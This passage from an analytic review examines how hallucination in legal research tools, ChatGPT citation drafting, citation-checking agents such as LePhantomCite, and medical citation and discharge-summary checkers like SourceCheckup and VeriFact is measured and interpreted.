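The real answer fails on content, and a lawyer would have to open the opinion and notice who was speaking to catch the error. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, argues that citing a real source that does not support the claim may be worse than inventing a case, because the citation looks authoritative.

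Graders did not assess citations in incorrect answers, so the results cannot show how many answers contained a bad citation.

Three graders divided up the answers. A fourth then regraded a random sample of 48, using only the written instructions and without seeing the first labels. Their labels matched on 41 answers, or 85.4%, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for legal work, but with only 48 answers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%. The seven mismatches are 15% of the sample, nearly as much as the lowest hallucination rate in the study. Some of these disagreements probably cancel out in the totals, but a difference of a few points between products is still weak evidence that one hallucinates less than another.

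### The rates, and what the incomplete answers hide

These percentages follow from the counts in the journal version:

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% | 49% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 63% | 8% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |
| Hallucinated, with incomplete answers left out | 21% | 44% | 46% | 47% |

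Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in 34 of 202 answers. But Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to most of the questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong or misgrounded. Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 with no database had about the same error rate on their complete answers. Only Lexis+ AI's complete answers were clearly more reliable than GPT-4's.

The hallucination rates would be higher if they also counted statements that lack the support they need. Magesh and colleagues grouped ungrounded answers with refusals, so their totals give only a range for this broader rate. The range is 17% to 35% for Lexis+ AI and 33% to 58% for Westlaw's tool.

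These rates are per answer, so longer answers have more room for errors. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's at its own error rate per word, and errors are independent, roughly 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. Westlaw's figure was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

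Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each product had retrieved and found that the products also failed in different ways. In 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, the search had missed the most relevant sources. Westlaw's search found useful documents more often, but 61% of its hallucinations involved an error in reasoning about them, as with *Bragg*. A hallucination could have more than one cause. Better search would therefore fix only some of these errors.

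### The dispute with the vendors

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI and did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Critics objected that Ask Practical Law AI was never meant for general research. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* explains that the company designed the product to decline questions outside its practice guides, which would make many of its incomplete answers correct behavior. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge officer, tried one of the published examples in the Westlaw tool and got the right answer.

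Daniel Ho, the senior researcher, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw product, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The company then provided access, and the team ran the same questions on it in late May. The objection was fair, but the Westlaw product hallucinated twice as often as the one tested first. Lambert himself told Artificial Lawyer, a legal technology site, that the vendors had promised too much. The site's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) includes his comments and the companies' statements.

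After the revision, Thomson Reuters objected to the choice of questions. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the study included types of questions the company rarely or never sees from customers. The company found about 90% accuracy in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. This was in one respect more careful than the Stanford procedure, in which most answers had a single initial grader.

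Magesh and colleagues concede that the hallucination rate they measured does not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in practice, and only the vendors know what customers ask. They chose difficult questions because those call for research and because the vendors had claimed to have solved hallucination. The Stanford team released a random half of its questions, answers and labels, and withheld the other half so that future models cannot memorize it. The team criticizes the vendors for reporting no benchmark results.

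The results by question type allow a partial check of Dahn's explanation. The false-premise and factual recall questions are the most likely to look strange to a vendor. Without them, the hallucination rate rises from 33% to 37% for Westlaw and from 17% to 19% for Lexis+ AI. Twenty questions, among the plainest in the set, ask for a well-known legal rule, such as the fair use factors. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of them, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. Twenty questions are too few for a precise rate, but unusual questions do not seem to account for most of Westlaw's errors. Customers' questions may still be easier than the Stanford ones in other ways.

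Jeff Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, objected that the researchers defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and said its own analysis found a much lower rate. LexisNexis used "hallucination-free linked legal citations" to mean that each link leads to a real document the user can open. Magesh and colleagues answer that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would pass that test. LexisNexis still used the study in its marketing, and its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promotes the finding that its product was accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

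A few months later, Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, preferred the word "errors" because customers care as much about real cases that a tool misapplies as about invented ones. That is close to the Stanford view, but Dahn objected to a single percentage, which treats a wrong footnote in a good answer the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. This objection applies to the Stanford rates, which do not separate trivial errors from serious ones.

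Dahn also argues that most errors do little harm because lawyers find them when they read the cited cases. But lawyers can catch an error this way only if the answer cites the case behind the error. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases, perhaps because the software blocks citations to decisions Westlaw has flagged as bad law. A lawyer who checked every citation in such an answer could still miss the error. Dahn also says lawyers would have to check everything even at an error rate of 1%. If so, the tool saves less time than it appears to.

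All of these products have changed since the study. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the team finished testing the old one, and Magesh and colleagues say their results do not cover it. They also noticed answers changing during the study. The rates of 17% and 33% describe software from the spring of 2024, not what LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters sells now.

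### A later test that included lawyers

Neither Stanford study measured how often lawyers make the same mistakes. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, added that comparison in October 2025. Its *VLAIR* (2025) tested three specialized products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a control group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions of the kinds that come up in private practice. Vals AI scored each response on three criteria. Accuracy, which made up half the score, required a substantively correct response with no incorrect elements.

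LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four AI products scored within four points of each other and were more accurate than the lawyers. Alexi reports 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers. It also claims that its product was 8% more likely than ChatGPT to cite valid primary law (cases, statutes and regulations).

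A tool with 80% accuracy may have a hallucination rate above or below 20%. The rate could be lower because some of the shortfall may come from missing or incomplete answers. It could be higher because a correct statement with a bad citation could pass on accuracy, although the Stanford graders would have called it a hallucination. The questions also differ from Stanford's, so the scores do not show whether legal products have improved since 2024. The lawyers' score is perhaps the most useful number. If lawyers got only 71%, a tool's error rate is a poor guide to its risk until someone compares it with the work the tool replaces. Some of the questions may also have had more than one defensible answer, which would lower everyone's score.

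The products from the Stanford study are missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that none of the market leaders appear in the results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its scores made public. Vendors have more reason to withhold poor scores than good ones, so the published results probably make the market as a whole look better than it is.

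## Finding fabricated citations in court filings: LePhantomCite

The Stanford researchers could compute a rate because they chose the questions and graded every answer. Nobody has a comparable record of the citations that lawyers and others file in court. Researchers have a list of the false citations that judges noticed, as well as tests that imitate court filings. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) ran two such tests. One measures how often ChatGPT models fabricate citations when asked for a legal document. The other, LePhantomCite, measures how well an AI agent finds errors that the researchers planted in real briefs.

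### Why 2,184 court cases are not a rate

Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about fake citations and other AI-hallucinated content (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database had 712 cases at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal software vendor.

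Each entry covers one case, which can involve many false citations. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, lists ten fabricated decisions.

A false citation enters Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, only if someone notices it, a court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin hears about the decision. Charlotin asks readers to send in any missing cases. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed or how many filings people write with AI, so nobody can use the database to calculate how often those filings contain false citations.

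In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson cite federal statistics that put pending civil cases at 633,000 in 2025. Dividing the 1,492 American cases by that number (about 0.2%) doesn't give a meaningful rate, because the database covers several years and includes state courts, and a single lawsuit can produce dozens of filings.

The growth is also hard to interpret. The count tripled in under ten months, which could mean that more people use AI, that the models make more errors, or that judges have started checking citations. To find out whether the models have improved, someone has to give them the same task and check everything they write.

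### Fabrication rates in eight versions of ChatGPT

Liu and colleagues collected filings in which courts had found AI hallucinations and inferred prompts that could have produced those filings. One prompt describes a woman's finances and asks for an objection, with relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation against waiving her court fees. The researchers gave the same 92 prompts to eight models, from a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Each had been the default model in the free version of ChatGPT, which people without a lawyer are likely to use.

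The models produced more than 8,000 citations. The researchers checked them all in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free nonprofit database of US court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the volume and page led to a case with a different name. For example, one citation gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

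The GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. Liu and colleagues calculate that if GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were equally reliable, the probability of so large a difference would be 0.001. They chose the best earlier model for this comparison, which slightly exaggerates the contrast. But the probability is still under 3% after multiplying by 28 to account for every possible pair among the eight models.

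These are claim-level rates, with each citation counted as one claim. If errors are independent, a document with 20 citations has about a 22% chance of containing a hallucinated one at GPT-4o's best rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so the number of bad ones can grow even if the rate per citation doesn't. They cite more obscure cases, too. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one version of GPT-4o was 105. A clerk is less likely to recognize an obscure case and has to look it up.

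All these rates are lower bounds, because the researchers counted only errors that a lookup can reveal. A citation with the right name, volume and page passed even if the court had held the opposite of what the document claimed. Westlaw's answer about *Bragg v. Linden Research* in the Stanford study would have passed.

The true rate for these 92 prompts must therefore be higher, but the rate for legal drafting in general could be higher or lower. The prompts come from filings that went wrong, which may involve harder or more unusual requests than most. The paper also describes no search tool for this experiment, and web search might reduce the number of invented cases. The newest model in the comparison is now a year old.

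### Five kinds of error, planted in old briefs

An American brief might cite a case in full as *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, the cited passage is on page 767, and the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993. Each part can be wrong on its own, and the brief can also misquote the decision or misstate what it held.

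Liu and colleagues sorted the errors they found in real filings into five types and then made similar ones by altering sound citations:

| Type of error | Example of a planted error | Number in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 133 S. Ct. 1017 becomes 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Wrong case name | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338, becomes *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
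| Wrong page | 830 F.3d at 514 becomes 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
| Misquotation | "falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | A ruling about one set of rules becomes a ruling about any private policies under Kansas law | 416 |

Non-existent citations and wrong names are reference failures, and misrepresented content is a content failure. Wrong pages and misquotations fall between the two, since the case may well support the claim even though the page or wording is wrong.

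The originals were 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A language model located the quotation and legal claim that went with each citation, and rewrote them to create the misquotations and misrepresentations. Software made the other changes. When it replaced a case name or invented a citation, it did so throughout the brief, so that an agent couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the same case. The researchers then cut the briefs into short excerpts and sampled 1,000, half of them with errors.

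Another 300 excerpts are models' statements of central holdings from the data of Dahl and colleagues, who had labeled them with their contradiction test. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 by hand against Westlaw and found only 42 sound. The contradiction test had passed 115, so at least 73 of those were false.

The whole dataset has 1,300 excerpts and 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad. Planting errors has a large advantage over collecting them because the researchers know where each one is, but planted errors may be unlike real ones. The software built non-existent citations from made-up reporter series, which an agent can spot more easily than an invented case in a real series. The misquotations swap one or two words for synonyms and keep the meaning, so they are hard to find but would rarely mislead anyone. A second, more senior expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresentations and agreed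 with 95% of the labels.

### How the checking agent works

The researchers built an agent that can run on different language models, and tested it with five, including OpenAI's GPT-5. It works through an excerpt as follows:

1. It lists every citation, quotation and legal claim and marks each one as pending.
2. It chooses the action that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. For a new citation, this usually means looking it up in CourtListener. If the lookup fails, the agent can search CourtListener by keyword or search the web.
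3. It downloads the opinion and searches it for the quoted words, or reads sections of it to check the legal claim and the page.
4. After each action, it updates the list, marking items as correct or hallucinated when it has enough evidence.
5. It returns the passages it considers hallucinated, after at most 30 steps.

In one excerpt, a brief quoted two phrases from pages 608–09 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. GPT-5 looked up page 608 and found nothing, then found the decision by looking up its first page. It confirmed both quotations in the text, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers. At step 28, a web search found other documents that gave page numbers for the quotations. GPT-5 still left the page reference as pending and correctly did not flag it.

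GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, even though the median excerpt has only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Running out of steps before it finished checking accounted for about 37% of the errors it missed. Lapses such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format accounted for another 31%. The longest brief in the collection has over 1,000 citations, so these problems would probably be worse on whole documents.

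### Two agents behind two headline scores

In the paper's abstract, GPT-5 has a recall of 84.4% and an F1 score of 55.0%. The best F1 score in the conclusion, 68.8%, belongs to a different system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8 with web search and access to CourtListener. F1 combines the agent's precision and recall with the same formula as F1@K.

| | GPT-5 in the researchers' agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
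|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| F1 | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors found, of 314 | 265 | about 197 |
| False alarms | about 385 | about 62 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages for the 390 excerpts that the researchers set aside for testing. GPT-5 found 68 more errors than Claude Code but also raised over 300 more false alarms. Claude Code has the higher F1 score, but a lawyer who could lose a case over one false citation might reasonably prefer GPT-5.

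Liu and colleagues calculated the scores per passage, not per citation or per excerpt. A passage can be a citation, a quotation or a sentence that states a legal claim. A flag is correct if the flagged passage contains the altered one or lies within it. So if an agent flags a citation when the altered passage is the quotation next to it, that counts as both a false alarm and a miss, although a lawyer who checked the citation would probably find the problem.

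Some flags scored as false alarms may be correct. GPT-5 flagged more than ten real mistakes that the original lawyers had made, such as citing 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659, and the researchers corrected the labels for these. But they reviewed only GPT-5's flags, and only those for non-existent citations, wrong names and misquotations. Other mistakes by the original lawyers may remain in the data, and correctly flagging one would lower an agent's measured precision.

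Other false alarms came from the test set's 132 sound citations that a CourtListener lookup does not find. Many of these use Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of the 132, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. Gemini often treated a missing record as proof of fabrication, while GPT-5 and Claude Code looked for the case elsewhere. Gemini's overall F1 score was lower with tools than without them. Its recall rose from 43.5% to 66.9%, but its precision fell from 25.3% to 16.9%.

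Recall also depends heavily on the type of error:

| Type of error | Number in the test set | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 31 | 100% | 94% |
| Wrong case name | 57 | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53 | 53% | 4% |
| Misquotation | 42 | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | 131 | 83% | 66% |

Five of the six systems did worst on wrong page numbers, and the sixth, Qwen3.6-27B, did about equally badly on wrong page numbers and misrepresented content. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that misrepresented content is the hardest type of error for every system. Misrepresented content is still the bigger worry because it can change the outcome of a case, which a wrong page number rarely does. GPT-5 missed about one in six misrepresentations, and Claude Code missed a third.

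Liu and colleagues blame the low scores on wrong pages mainly on missing data, because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers. That is probably only part of the explanation. About 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text, but GPT-5 missed 47% of the wrong pages. In a May 2026 version of the paper, GPT-5 found only 18.2% of them, so its score nearly tripled within months with no change in what the public can read for free. Claude Code's 4% may also be partly due to its different tools and shorter prompt.

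### What happens when bad citations are rare

About a quarter of the citations in the dataset (1,107 of 4,499) are bad. Liu and colleagues chose a high share so that the test would contain enough errors of each type, and they note that this share does not match real documents. Recall should stay about the same when errors are rarer, but precision will fall.

The size of this effect depends on how often the agent flags a sound citation. The paper does not report that rate, but the other scores give a rough estimate. Suppose an agent gives one verdict per citation and performs equally well on the whole dataset. GPT-5 would then find 84.4% of the 1,107 bad citations, or 934. At a precision of 40.8%, it would flag about 2,290 citations in total. About 1,356 of those would be false alarms, or 40% of the 3,392 sound citations. The same calculation gives about 6% for Claude Code. Both estimates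 are probably too high, because the agents could flag several passages for one citation.

If *r* is recall, *f* the share of sound citations that the agent flags and *b* the base rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 1,000 citations. Its lower rows use the fabrication rates of GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o model as base rates.

| Bad citations per 1,000 | GPT-5: found | GPT-5: false alarms | GPT-5: precision | Claude Code: found | Claude Code: false alarms | Claude Code: precision |
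|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| 66 | 56 | 373 | 13% | 41 | 60 | 41% |
| 12 | 10 | 395 | 2.5% | 8 | 64 | 11% |

At the lowest base rate, a clerk using the GPT-5 agent would investigate about 40 flags for each real error. A court that treated every flag as misconduct would mostly accuse people who had done nothing wrong.

The same results look better if the agent only decides which citations a person should check first. Given 1,000 citations, 66 of them bad, Claude Code would flag about 101, and 41 of those would be bad. A clerk could find most of the errors by checking a tenth of the citations. Claude Code would miss the other 25 bad citations, including most of the ones that are hardest for a person to notice.

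### Three other tests from 2026

Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested how well models cite cases from memory. They described the legal problem in each of 1,000 US court opinions and asked 21 models to name the cases the court had cited. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the court did not cite it, and omitting a case the court cited also lowers the score, so this result does not mean that 93% of the model's citations were fabricated.

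Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate" above 94% for 20 of the 21 models. This is the share of answers scoring 40 or less that named a specific case. Like the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, it covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails. The prompt also discouraged the models from abstaining by telling them to list the relevant citations directly. When the researchers told the models to admit uncertainty, they gave fewer misleading answers but no more correct ones.

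*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) helps explain the trouble with page numbers. Verma altered real citations from court opinions and briefs, then asked each model whether the text of the cited page or case supported the claim. The models had that text, so missing data could not explain their errors. The fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to an unrelated case, but only 37–61% of wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

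In one of these tests, the altered citation led to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted it as support for a rule about reading statements in context, quoting text that was not on the page. In about two-thirds of the misses that Verma examined, GPT-5 claimed the page expressly stated something it did not. It seems to have recognized the right general topic and assumed the rest. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

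A stricter prompt, which told the models to look for the quoted words on the page, raised the share of wrong pages they caught in court opinions by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also made every model flag more sound citations. Verma reports that GPT-5.4, with its reasoning mode on and the ordinary prompt, caught 59.8% of wrong pages in court opinions and flagged 13.1% of sound citations. At those rates, if 20 citations in 1,000 had the wrong page, it would catch about 12 and raise about 128 false alarms. Some of the pages labeled wrong may support the claim, since legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the labels only 84–88% of the time.

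Models did much better in *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which tests them on PARCEL, a dataset of 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. A model gets the full opinion and one claim, and has to decide whether the opinion supports the claim, contradicts it or does not address it. The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. The researchers had used the same model to collect the real examples they based the claims on, so familiarity with the style may have helped it.

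PARCEL is easier than LePhantomCite in that the agent does not have to find the opinion or work out which statement to check. Even so, the seven models overall accepted 15.4% of the claims that the opinion did not address, compared with 4.3% of the claims it contradicted. Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. The higher acceptance rate for unaddressed claims matters for hallucinations because an invented detail usually adds something to a source without contradicting it.

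Some of these errors depend on how strictly one reads the source. One claim says an appeal involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, which covers exactly that offense. Demir and Canbaz label the claim unsupported because the words do not appear in the opinion, so most of the models were marked wrong for treating it as supported. A New York lawyer would probably also have considered it supported.

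## Checking medical statements against cited sources and patient records

Evaluators can check a medical statement against published sources or against the patient's records, and the two checks can give opposite results.

Suppose an agent drafts a discharge summary, which tells a patient's other doctors what happened in the hospital. The agent writes, "For atrial fibrillation, she went home on apixaban at the standard dose of 5 mg twice a day." Apixaban is a blood thinner that lowers the risk of stroke in people with this irregular heartbeat, and 5 mg twice a day is the standard dose. But this patient is 84 and weighs 52 kilograms. The drug's label recommends half the standard dose for a patient of her age and weight, and her doctor prescribed 2.5 mg.

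| Claim in the sentence | Drug label | Patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day | Supports it | Does not address it |
| She has atrial fibrillation | Does not address it | Supports it |
| She went home on 5 mg twice a day | Does not address it, but 5 mg is the standard dose | Contradicts it |

An evaluator who looked up only the standard dose would find nothing wrong with the sentence. The patient's family doctor might then renew the prescription at twice the right dose and put her at risk of serious bleeding.

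A summary can match the patient's record and still repeat its errors. If the hospital doctor had prescribed 5 mg by mistake, the record would support the summary, and only the label would show that the dose was too high for her.

### Links that work and links that support the answer

For published sources, the most detailed test is SourceCheckup. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used it to test seven models on 800 questions. One of the researchers was Daniel Ho, who also led the Stanford study of legal tools. Their preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), describes an earlier round with five models and 1,200 questions, which went as follows:

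1. GPT-4 read a web page and wrote a question based on it. The pages came in equal numbers from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, UpToDate, which is a reference work for doctors, and r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people put medical questions to doctors.
2. The model under test gave a short answer and a list of links to support it.
3. GPT-4 split the answer into statements. For example, it turned a sentence about how often a genetic condition causes disease in men and in women into two statements, one for each sex.
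4. Software downloaded the linked pages.
5. GPT-4 compared every statement with every page. An answer with three statements and two links required six comparisons.

Wu and colleagues compared every statement with every linked page because some models put a link after each statement and others put their links at the end of a paragraph. A statement counts as supported if at least one of the pages supports it, even if the model cited that page for a different sentence, so the test is lenient.

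The preprint gives three scores for each model:

| | Links that work | Statements supported | Answers with every statement supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Subtracting the last two columns from 100% gives claim-level and response-level hallucination rates, with groundedness as the standard.

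The four models without search wrote their links from memory. Most of the broken links had probably never worked, because the Internet Archive had old copies of at most 6.5% of those the researchers looked up. Between 44% and 68% of these models' working links supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search. Web search removed most of the irrelevant links and nearly all the broken ones.

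Even so, 31% of the statements from GPT-4 with search had no support, in many cases because citations were missing. The model gave no sources in over 20% of its answers, despite an explicit request, and every statement in such an answer counts as unsupported. If those answers were as long as the others, they account for about two-thirds of the unsupported statements, and roughly 87% of the statements in answers with sources had support. The graders in the Stanford legal study would have called a correct answer without citations incomplete rather than hallucinated.

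Unsupported statements were also concentrated in certain answers. GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per answer. If each statement had an independent 69% chance of being supported, only about 10% of answers would have been fully supported, but 54% were.

GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to those based on Reddit posts. The gap may arise because a search engine can find the page a question came from, and this model cited the Mayo Clinic's site more than any other. Patients' own questions are probably more like the Reddit ones, so the overall score of 54% may overstate how well the model does in everyday use.

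The published article reports nearly the same results for a later model, GPT-4o with web search. About 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Both models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Wu and colleagues measured groundedness instead of factuality because medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is true. They acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by quoting known sources word for word. An outdated page can also support a statement that doctors no longer accept. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, therefore adds a test of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation, given the source's date, study design and population. A page that gives the standard dose of apixaban supports the first claim in the example but is a poor guide to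 treating a light 84-year-old.

### How well GPT-4 agreed with doctors

GPT-4 wrote the questions, split the answers into statements and judged those statements, so Wu and colleagues asked doctors to check each step. One doctor found that all of 100 sampled questions could be answered from the pages they were based on. The same doctor checked 72 answers and found that all 330 statements GPT-4 had extracted were in the text, and that GPT-4 had missed six others.

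Three doctors judged 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88.0% of pairs, and the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average.

This comparison favors GPT-4, because a majority verdict is more stable than one doctor's opinion. The doctors agreed with the majority on 90% to 95% of pairs, although each had helped to form it. Comparing GPT-4 with each doctor separately is fairer. It agreed with them on 85%, 88% and 81% of pairs. The average, about 85%, is the same as the doctors' agreement with one another, so by this measure GPT-4 was about as reliable as another doctor.

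GPT-4 was also judging its own answers in those 284 pairs. On another 100 pairs from Claude 2.1, it agreed with the doctors 89% of the time, so it showed no obvious bias toward its own answers.

The doctors also reviewed 110 statements from GPT-4 with search that the judge had marked as unsupported, and agreed that 105 were unsupported, a precision of about 95% for this model. The researchers did not report a similar review of statements the judge had marked as supported, which would show how many unsupported statements it missed.

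### VeriFact: checking a summary against the patient's notes

A discharge summary usually has no links to follow. The evidence for a single sentence may be anywhere in the notes that doctors and nurses wrote during the stay. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a judge that searches those notes for each claim:

1. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, splits the summary into short claims. In an alternative version, software cuts it into whole sentences.
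2. VeriFact splits the notes in the patient's record in the same way and stores the results as a database of facts.
3. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant facts, up to 50 of them, with the date and type of the note each came from.
4. Llama reads the claim and the facts and gives a verdict with a short explanation.

There are three possible verdicts. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim. "Not Supported" means the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it. "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention the claim, which could be a hallucination or true but unrecorded.

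In one example, a summary stated that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. Septic shock is a common reason for putting a patient on a breathing tube, so a search of the medical literature would have given no reason to doubt the claim. But according to the patient's notes, staff had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. VeriFact marked the claim Not Supported.

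VeriFact's verdict on a claim depends on which facts it retrieves. Its agreement with clinicians rose as it retrieved more facts, and was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Some claims probably fail because VeriFact did not retrieve the note that supports them.

Splitting the text can create false claims too. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions they had ruled out. Llama then extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot detect.

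### When clinicians disagree about what is false

To test VeriFact, Chung and colleagues used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymized hospital records. For each patient, they had the doctor's original account of the hospital stay and one written by Llama. The accounts yielded 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement, and the majority verdict became the standard. Additional doctors settled the 478 cases without a majority.

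| Accounts written by Llama | Agreement among clinicians | VeriFact's agreement with the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Split into short claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Split into whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts in a record better than the average clinician, but the evidence for this is weak. As in Wu and colleagues' test, they compared the judge with a majority verdict and the clinicians with one another. The 92.7% is also the best result from many configurations they tried on the same patients. For short claims, VeriFact is only 0.3 points ahead even in this favorable comparison.

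Most statements in Llama's accounts were sound, and clinicians easily agree on sound statements. They agreed far less about errors. When at least one clinician chose Not Supported, agreement was 31% to 34%, or 0.00 to 0.09 on a scale like kappa's.

Some of this drop is automatic, because selecting statements that at least one clinician rejected removes every statement that all three accepted. But agreement is still very low. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, or 33%. An average near 33% therefore suggests that all three rarely rejected the same statement. If so, the majority verdicts on errors rest mostly on two-to-one votes, and a judge that disagrees with the majority may often agree with one of the clinicians.

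Time pressure may have contributed, since the clinicians spent 1,618 hours on the task, or less than two and a half minutes per verdict, and some statements require a search through many notes. Not Supported and Not Addressed are also hard to tell apart. VeriFact tended to label statements Not Supported where clinicians labeled them Not Addressed.

Clinicians agreed less often on the accounts that doctors wrote, at 73.3% for short claims and 66.6% for sentences. Those doctors had talked to patients and read notes from other wards, but MIMIC-III contains mainly notes from intensive care. Many of their statements therefore had no support in the available record but may still have been true. When Chung and colleagues merged the two negative verdicts into one, VeriFact matched the clinicians on about 79% of these statements.

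The same problem affects comparisons between doctors and models. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers*, a news report on the study, quotes its finding that the models made more omissions and inaccuracies but that physicians were just as likely to make hallucination-type errors. The study suggests one possible reason is that physicians added new information that was not yet in the notes. Some of their apparent hallucinations may therefore have been accurate.

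VeriFact also treats the record as true. Records contain misdiagnoses and outdated information that staff have copied from note to note, and an error can remain in old notes after a doctor corrects it in a new one. VeriFact may retrieve the old note and pass a summary that repeats the mistake.

### Counting what a summary leaves out

VeriFact checks only the statements a summary contains, so it doesn't detect omissions. Leaving apixaban out of the summary would lower the agent's hallucination rate, but the patient might then stop taking the drug and have a stroke.

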